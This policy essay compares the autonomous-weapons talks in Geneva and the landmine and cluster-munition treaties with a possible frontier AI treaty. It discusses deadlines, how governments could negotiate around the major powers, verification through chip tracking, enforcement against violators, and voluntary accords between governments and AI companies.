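A deadline puts pressure on whoever would lose most by missing it, which in Geneva was the side that had asked for the deadline. Without an agreement, Austria and Brazil would have had no mandate and no expert group, so they had more and more reason to accept a weaker text as the hours passed. Russia had almost no reason to accept a stronger one, because it would have been free to build what it liked if the talks failed. The date in Guterres's appeal may have made this worse, because campaigners and the press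 had presented the meeting as a last chance.

Governments can ignore a date in an appeal, but they have to make a decision when a mandate expires. Without a new mandate for the experts, talks would have ended in the one forum where the opponents have a veto, and some governments would then have tried to negotiate elsewhere. Russia and the United States probably preferred two more years of discussion in Geneva to that, which may be why they accepted a new mandate.

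The deadline also helped the campaign organise. It gave foreign ministries a reason to work out a position before November 2026, because busy ministers are more likely to act on an issue that has a deadline. The number of governments ready to negotiate rose quickly in the final year, but the experts' text was taking shape at the same time, so the deadline does not explain the whole increase.

Frontier AI campaigners could get this benefit too, but they would find it harder to pressure the governments that matter most. The United States has no formal veto over an Assembly resolution, but an agreement without it would leave many of the leading AI companies free to continue. In September 2026 President Donald Trump spoke against tighter controls on AI and said the world should not "kill the golden goose", according to NV. A government with this view loses nothing when an appeal's deadline passes,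 and can even cite the missed date as evidence that limits have no international support.

The same powers can discuss limits when they choose the subject and the timing. Shortly before the Review Conference, Russia was reportedly talking with China and the United States about a mutual commitment to restrict AI in nuclear arsenals. Their leaders planned a summit in Shenzhen in the same week as the Geneva talks, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026). These were only talks, and a promise about nuclear weapons might require little of these governments, since none of them wants a machine to start a nuclear war. But each would get a promise from the two rivals it worries about most, while the seven-country proposal in Geneva offered Russia nothing comparable.

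Frontier AI campaigners might therefore do better to work towards dates governments have already chosen, such as a summit between American and Chinese leaders, than to announce their own. Leaders dislike leaving a summit with nothing to announce, which gives officials on both sides a reason to finish something. Campaigners would have to bring a narrow proposal that both governments could accept, and would probably have little influence over the final wording.

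Campaigners can also set deadlines for governments that already accept the goal. They could ask a friendly government to submit a draft resolution to the First Committee by a particular October, or to pass a national law by a certain year. If the government missed the date, campaigners would know whom to press. If the resolution created a working group, the sponsors should give the group an end date and say beforehand what they will do if it finishes without a result.

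Delay is a more serious problem for frontier AI than for autonomous weapons. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said after the Geneva talks. Every year of delay allows more autonomous weapons onto the battlefield, but governments could still restrict them afterwards, as they did with landmines. Campaigners against superintelligence do not expect governments to have that chance once it is built. If they are right that it could arrive within a few years, two years of talks about an unspecified instrument could use up most of the time available.

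That makes very short deadlines tempting, but if the date passes and nothing terrible happens, opponents will say the danger was exaggerated. The campaigns could protect themselves by explaining that the date is when governments need rules in place, not a prediction of when the dangerous system will appear. They could also tie part of their demand to events instead of the calendar, for example by asking governments to agree to meet within thirty days if a developer reports a particular dangerous ability. Such a promise would be easier to obtain than a treaty, but it would depend on companies reporting honestly, so governments would first need their own means of testing the systems.

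## Making a treaty without the major powers

Twice in the past thirty years, governments that could not get a weapon banned through the CCW have written a separate treaty to ban it. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty. Since the Geneva talks ended in November 2026 without a negotiating mandate, campaigners have urged governments to write a separate treaty on autonomous weapons too.

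### How governments banned landmines and cluster munitions

In the mid-1990s the CCW's parties reviewed their rules on landmines, which were then maiming people in Afghanistan, Angola and Cambodia. They agreed on stricter rules that fell far short of a ban. According to Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022), 75 states that wanted to go further met in Ottawa in October 1996. As the meeting closed, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged them to negotiate a treaty and return to sign it at the end of 1997.

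Diplomats worked on the text in Vienna, Bonn, Johannesburg and Brussels. Only governments that signed a declaration committing them to finish a treaty by the end of the year could take a full part in the final negotiations, held in Oslo that September. Others could attend as observers. The rules allowed a two-thirds majority to outvote an objector, though nobody had to use them. The United States asked for a geographic exception and looser definitions, and campaigners helped defeat both. In December, 121 states signed.

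Norway copied the method ten years later. Israel had used cluster munitions heavily in Lebanon in the summer of 2006, and that autumn several CCW parties proposed a protocol on them. Others refused, so Norway announced on the last day of the Review Conference that it would start its own process. Only 46 states endorsed its goal in February 2007, but 107 adopted the treaty in Dublin fifteen months later.

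Norway and a small group of allies wrote the drafts themselves and revised them after each conference. They avoided listing alternative wordings in square brackets, so the weakest option did not remain under negotiation until the last night. Norway also helped poorer countries pay to attend, and dozens of people injured by mines and cluster munitions took part.

Human Rights Watch gives much of the credit to a common purpose, since everyone negotiating had already accepted the goal. But a conference can reach agreement quickly by leaving out the governments whose weapons people worry about most, and its treaty does not bind those governments.

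### Ways round the veto

| Route | Precedent | Main difficulty for autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote inside the CCW | No protocol so far | Opponents can block the change of rules |
| Negotiations opened by the General Assembly | Nuclear ban treaty, 2017 | Supporters have never proposed it in a resolution |
| Stand-alone conference | Landmines, 1997; cluster munitions, 2008 | No government has taken the lead |
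| Political declaration | US-led declaration on military AI, 2023 | Nobody has to comply |

Rosert and Sauer advised the campaign in 2020 to stay in the CCW, challenge its consensus principle and lobby for a majority vote. This would keep the talks in a forum the military powers already belong to. But the parties also adopt their rules of procedure by consensus, so Russia could block the change. In November 2026 Russia blocked even the adoption of the conference's agenda.

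A majority could call a vote anyway and risk the others walking out. Few governments seem to want that. When Switzerland and 15 other states complained in 2021 about abuse of the consensus practice, they asked only that governments invoke it "responsibly and seldom". Many governments probably want to keep a veto in case someone proposes restricting one of their own weapons. This route to a binding treaty looks the least likely to work.

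The General Assembly has opened treaty negotiations on weapons before. In 2016, 123 states voted for a conference to negotiate a ban on nuclear weapons. Delegates met for a week in March 2017 and for three weeks that summer, then adopted a treaty with one vote against and one abstention. Under the CCW's consensus practice, the single vote against would have blocked it. The nuclear-armed states stayed away, which helped the others finish quickly.

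Campaigners would have less access on this route than in the Ottawa and Oslo processes, because the nuclear negotiators closed the meetings on the final text to campaigners and the Red Cross. A mandate to negotiate should get enough votes. Løvold reports 163 votes in favour of the October 2026 resolution, and a mandate would get fewer but would not need nearly that many.

Political declarations take the least effort. In February 2023 the United States published one on the military use of AI and autonomy, and more than fifty governments had endorsed it by the end of 2024. These governments promised that senior officials would oversee the most consequential uses, that operators would have proper training, and that people could switch off a system that misbehaved. The first version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the United States dropped that passage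 from the version it opened for endorsement in November 2023. China and Russia endorsed neither version.

The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on military AI in the same month. More than 60 countries, including the United States and China, signed the statement at The Hague. A similar number backed the next statement, in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, 35 of 85 countries signed, by Reuters' count, and neither the United States nor China was among them. The major powers dropped out even though these texts were voluntary and required very little. Keeping their support is the usual reason to accept a voluntary text.

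### Why the campaign stayed in Geneva

Autonomous weapons reached the UN through the Human Rights Council, where Christof Heyns presented his report in May 2013. Six months later governments moved the subject to the CCW. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch explains in Just Security (2023) that most governments wanted to treat it as a question about the laws of war. The early years in Geneva were useful because governments that had never thought about the weapons worked out positions there and came to support the two-tier approach.

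It is harder to explain why they stayed so long afterwards. Human Rights Watch told them to leave in November 2022. The last Review Conference had failed to produce a negotiating mandate, much as the 2006 conference had failed to produce one for cluster munitions. In March 2022, Russia held up the first two days of a five-day expert meeting because its officials could not travel to Geneva, ostensibly because of sanctions.

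No government followed Norway's example by starting treaty talks outside the CCW. Norway had acted within months of a war that left unexploded submunitions across southern Lebanon, and in 2022 there was no comparable evidence of harm from autonomous weapons. In 2023 the CCW's experts received a mandate to write treaty elements, which gave supporters a reason to wait. As the text improved, they had more to lose by starting again elsewhere. Many supporters were also American allies that wanted the United States to take part in the negotiations.

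In September 2025, 42 states declared themselves ready to negotiate "within the CCW", according to Automated Decision Research. Løvold reports that the seven keenest governments were still proposing a CCW protocol in October 2026.

It was reasonable for supporters of a treaty to stay in the CCW until 2023, but staying after that looks like a mistake, because they had just won 164 votes in New York and could have held a conference of willing states while the experts carried on in Geneva. Norway had done this with cluster munitions. The CCW went on discussing those weapons for three years after the Dublin treaty, and the United States pressed for a weaker protocol there. In 2011, members of the new treaty helped to block that protocol by refusing consensus.

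### What campaigners propose now

On the day the Geneva talks ended, Max Tegmark asked frustrated governments to take the issue "elsewhere, to an assembly where their voices will be heard", according to Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026). He probably meant the General Assembly, though he could also have meant a new conference. Løvold also concluded that serious governments would have to go elsewhere. In a comment under Løvold's article, Paul Hannon of Mines Action Canada wrote that the remaining pathways to a treaty "do not lead through the CCW".

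None of them named a host or a date. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Global Issues that a version of the Oslo process would depend on what the CCW produces in 2027 and 2028 and, if it produces nothing, on whether the pro-treaty majority has the will to act.

Waiting until the end of 2028 to see what the Geneva talks produce would suit Russia. Supporters could instead take part in the talks and also hold their own conference in 2027. They have enough countries, since Norway began the cluster munitions process with 46, and 98 backed a binding instrument on autonomous weapons in November 2026. They still need a government willing to host the conference and annoy the United States.

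Austria, Ireland and Mexico are the obvious candidates to lead treaty negotiations without the major powers. All three belonged to the core groups that led the landmine, cluster munition and nuclear ban negotiations, and they sponsored the October 2026 proposal on autonomous weapons. Their diplomats know how to run such a process, but their governments have so far chosen not to.

### What the bans changed

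The countries that joined the two treaties have largely done what they promised. According to Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, 94 members of the landmine treaty have together destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and 32 members have finished clearing their land. By 2022, members of the cluster munitions treaty had destroyed 99% of their declared stocks, and Human Rights Watch knew of no member that had used the weapons since 2008. *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Fruet, 2026) notes that governments also meet regularly under the treaty, most recently in Laos in the autumn of 2026.

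Supporters argue that a ban stigmatises a weapon so strongly that countries outside the treaty also stop using it. If they are right, the absence of the United States or Russia matters much less.

There is some evidence that a treaty can change behavior even in countries that have not joined it. Docherty points out that the United States has not used cluster munitions since 2003, apart from one attack in Yemen. Human Rights Watch says that many of the 47 countries that have stockpiles but have not joined the cluster munitions treaty are phasing them out. Textron, the last American manufacturer, announced in 2016 that it would stop making the weapons, after orders fell and political opposition grew.

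But the United States had already gone five years without using cluster munitions when governments adopted the treaty. The 2003 invasion of Iraq was the country's last war for many years against a large conventional army, the kind of target these weapons suit best. A lack of suitable targets would explain much of the restraint, though stigma may explain some of it.

The war in Ukraine was a harder test of the stigma against cluster munitions. Russia and Ukraine, which are both outside the treaty, had been firing their own since 2022. Docherty wrote in May 2023 that NATO countries had rejected Ukraine's requests for the weapons, but the United States began sending them that July. The stigma made them embarrassing to supply, but the American government did so anyway once it thought Ukraine needed them.

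The nuclear ban treaty is a test of the same idea with weapons that their owners consider vital. By October 2022 it had 68 members, none of which had nuclear weapons. Human Rights Watch says the treaty has strengthened the norm against these weapons. It may have, but no nuclear-armed state has given up its arsenal because of the treaty.

Stigma seems to restrain outsiders mostly when a weapon is not very useful to them. Armies increasingly want autonomous weapons, so a treaty banning them would probably do little to restrain countries that don't join. A treaty of willing states could still stop its members from making and selling the weapons, and it would give banks and manufacturers a reason to stay out of the business. It would also define meaningful human control, and American allies in the treaty would have to raise that definition whenever they planned a joint operation. These gains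 would justify holding a conference, but the treaty would not keep the weapons out of a war between Russia and one of its neighbours.

### Five countries leave the landmine treaty

Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland withdrew from the landmine treaty in 2025 and 2026, and Lithuania also left the cluster munitions treaty. All five cited national security, according to the Harvard clinic. They border Russia, which never joined either treaty and has used both weapons in Ukraine.

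Ukraine could not leave in the same way. A withdrawal normally takes effect after six months, but if the country is at war by then, it stays bound until the fighting ends. In July 2025, Ukraine instead announced that it was suspending the treaty, a step the clinic calls unlawful.

The clinic advises campaigners to present such setbacks as the actions of particular states and not as the collapse of the norm. This advice has some merit, since more than 150 countries remain in the landmine treaty, including Norway, which also borders Russia. But the pattern of departures is hard to dismiss. Members that faced little danger stayed, while those that thought they might soon have to fight a country that had never joined left.

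An autonomous weapons treaty without Russia would put the same countries in the same position, and they would know this before they signed. Poland or Finland might join if the treaty banned only weapons they did not expect to need, but they are unlikely to give up drones that Ukraine has found useful against the Russian army.

A country that leaves the landmine treaty after six months' notice still has to buy and lay mines, and its neighbours can watch it do so. But a developer could complete a large training run in about six months. If a frontier AI treaty had the same clause, a member could announce its departure and have the forbidden system ready soon after the obligation ended. Drafters would need a longer notice period, and inspections that continued until its last day.

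### When one country is enough

A landmine treaty does some good no matter how many countries stay out, because every army that gives up mines leaves fewer in the ground. If five armies lay equal numbers of mines and four stop, farmers face about a fifth of the danger they did before.

A treaty without the major powers would not reduce the danger that worries ControlAI and MIRI, because an AI system that nobody can control would threaten every country, whoever built it. If four of five capable developers stop and the fifth builds such a system, the four that stopped have protected nobody. Economists call this a weakest-link problem, because the outcome depends on whoever does least.

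If five actors could each build such a system, and each independently has a 90% chance of complying with a treaty, the chance that all five comply is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The chance that at least one does not is about 41%. The table gives this second figure for other assumptions.

| Capable actors | Each 90% likely to comply | Each 95% likely | Each 99% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 10% | 2% |
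| 5 | 41% | 23% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 40% | 10% |

A treaty also has to last. If each of the five has a 99% chance of complying in any one year, the chance of at least one breach within ten years is about 40%.

These figures are only illustrative, since nobody knows the real probabilities and governments do not decide independently. If all five watched each other so closely that either all complied or none did, the chance of a breach would stay at 10%. But a rumour that one was cheating could make each of the others less likely to comply.

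A breach also might not lead to catastrophe, because the violator might fail to build anything dangerous or might be able to control it. A partial treaty could therefore still help by reducing the number of attempts. If five developers each had a 10% chance of losing control of a system, the combined risk would be 41%. If a treaty stopped three of them, the risk would fall to 19%. That reduction would be well worth having, but a treaty of willing states would probably stop the three developers that were furthest behind, and the other two might hire their engineers.

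The world has solved a weakest-link problem before by eradicating smallpox, which could return from any country that still had it. Every country had eliminated it by 1980, and the United States and the Soviet Union both supported the effort during the Cold War. But no government gained anything from smallpox outbreaks, whereas some governments believe that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a great deal. A campaign has to change that belief, or at least convince those governments that their rivals have stopped.

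The most serious objection to copying the Ottawa and Oslo processes is that a conference of 100 countries with no frontier developers among them could write an excellent treaty on superintelligence in fifteen months and barely reduce the danger.

### Fewer countries to persuade

The usual reply is that a frontier AI treaty needs far fewer countries. Anyone with a workshop can make a landmine, but training the most capable models takes many thousands of advanced chips, which few companies can make. The United States and China are home to most of the leading developers. An agreement between their governments and those of the main suppliers, in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, would address most of the problem.

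Suppliers can also restrain a country that has not agreed to any limits. The Dutch government, under American pressure, has never let ASML sell its most advanced lithography machines to China. Chinese firms have had to make AI chips with older equipment, which has slowed them down but not stopped them. Landmine campaigners could not restrain Russia this way, because its army did not depend on a foreign supplier for mines.

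Supplier countries would have much less leverage over the United States. ASML's machines contain American parts, which gives the US government legal power over their export, and American companies design most of the chips. The Netherlands could refuse to sell, but it would be confronting its main military ally over an industry that ally regards as vital. Taiwan depends on American protection and, since it is not a UN member, could not easily join a UN treaty. Chips already sold would keep working whatever the suppliers decided.

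A frontier AI treaty needs only a small number of countries, but this is an advantage only if the United States and China are both willing to join. If they are, the treaty might be easier to conclude than a weapons treaty that needs dozens of armies, but without them it would achieve less than the landmine treaty did. The campaign for a frontier AI treaty therefore cannot leave the major powers to join later.

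### Checking who complies

The American and Chinese governments would each want proof that the other had stopped training forbidden models. Inspectors could at least find the largest AI data centres, which the research group Epoch AI has tracked using satellite images and building permits. But satellite images can't show whether a data centre is being used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions.

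Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to tell the difference in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). It has three parts:

- Each advanced chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was working on, in a form that its owner could not later alter.
- A developer would keep records of every large training run, detailed enough for an inspector to confirm that they really produced the model in the snapshots.
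- Governments would track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody could build up a hidden stock.

Inspectors would only need to check a random sample of a country's registered chips, whereas no comparable check is possible for the software in a drone. If 5% of the chips had been used in an illegal run, a random sample of 60 would miss all of them with probability 0.95⁶⁰, which is less than 5%.

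The sampling works only if the chips are registered and the snapshots are genuine, and neither condition is met today. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, identified six largely independent methods that states could eventually use, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. It also warned that developers had yet to build or stress-test many of these technologies. An agreement signed soon would have to start with cruder methods, such as resident inspectors and sealed buildings.

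Smuggling suggests how hard it would be to track the chips. The Center for a New American Security estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Meta trained the largest of its Llama 3.1 models that year on about 16,000 chips. A treaty could do better at catching smuggled chips, since no registry existed to track them. Smuggled chips end up scattered among many buyers, but a determined government might still collect enough of them for a secret project.

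Inspectors would also have to monitor more than the initial training. Developers improve models afterward with further training, and get better answers by letting a model work on a question for longer. The chips used for both look as if they are serving ordinary customers. Since researchers need less computation every year to reach a given level of ability, a secret project could become smaller and harder to find over time.

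Verification is therefore more promising for frontier AI than for autonomous weapons, but it is not ready. It would probably detect a very large project run on known chips, though it might miss a slow one run on chips that nobody had counted.

### What happens to a cheat

The treaty on biological weapons shows the risk of agreements that nobody can check. The Soviet Union joined it in the 1970s and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history for more than a decade. Other governments had suspicions, but the treaty did not provide for inspectors. Under its terms, they could take a serious complaint only to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

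Even with inspectors, a frontier AI treaty could run into the same veto if it relied on the UN Security Council to punish violations. The United States, China and Russia could each block penalties against themselves or their allies. Treaty members could agree in advance on penalties that need no Council vote, such as cutting off chips and spare parts, but these would hurt a smaller country badly and have less effect on one that makes its own chips.

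Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, went further in *Time* in 2023, writing that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. His reasoning is consistent, since a country that believed the data centre would kill everyone would accept a great deal of risk to stop it. But the most likely violators include countries with nuclear weapons, and bombing one of them could start the kind of war the treaty is meant to make less likely. The threat might be credible against a small country, but hardly anyone would believe it if it were made against China or the United States.

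An accusation of a secret training run could also be wrong. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons it did not have, before UN inspectors had finished looking for them. Evidence of such a run would be at least as ambiguous as the evidence against Iraq, because a large computing centre has many lawful uses. Governments would have good reason to fear a treaty that permitted force on suspicion, and would stay out of it.

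Another objection is that an agency that knows where every advanced chip is, and can stop any training run, would hold great power over the world's economy. Governments would worry about spies among the inspectors, and companies about their trade secrets. Baker and colleagues accept that verification needs safeguards against abuse. Those safeguards would have to restrain the agency without making violations easier to hide, and negotiators could spend years arguing over the details.

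Campaigners would do best to ask first for the parts of a treaty that would be useful even if it is never agreed. A registry of advanced chips would help governments enforce the export controls they already have. Two rivals could also test inspection methods on a few data centres before promising to limit anything.

### Two voluntary agreements

Governments and companies have also made promises without a treaty. President Trump and six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The name can mislead, because the administration now uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, as The Next Web reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

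| | White House accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | United States | Six, including France and Canada |
| Companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX | Ten, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI |
| Main promises | Internal safety teams and outside auditors | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents |
| Dates | Teams and auditors by 31 December 2026; minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 | None |
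| Limit on what companies may build | None | None |

The accord looks stronger than the Paris Call. It covers Google and Meta, which did not sign the Call, as well as the company that designs most of the chips. It also sets dates, which Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), so by New Year anyone will be able to see whether the six have appointed auditors, whereas the Paris Call lets each signatory decide for itself whether testing is appropriate.

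The Paris Call has the advantage of being international. If signatories do warn one another about serious incidents, governments with no frontier developer will hear about dangers they would otherwise learn of from the newspapers. The accord is between one government and its own industry, and a later president could drop it. China signed neither, so neither gives American companies any assurance about their Chinese competitors.

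Voluntary promises have a poor record in this field. Google promised not to build AI for weapons and dropped the promise less than seven years later, and the summit declarations on military AI lost American and Chinese support within three years. The two agreements discussed here may last longer because they require so little. But they cannot substitute for a treaty on superintelligence, since a company could keep every promise in both and still build superintelligence.

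Outside audits of AI companies could be useful practice for treaty inspections. An auditor has to work out what to look at inside a company, how to protect its secrets and what to do when it refuses access, and treaty inspectors would face the same questions. Campaigners should therefore press for the auditors' methods and main findings to be public, because the Chinese government will not rely on an audit that only the company and the White House have read.
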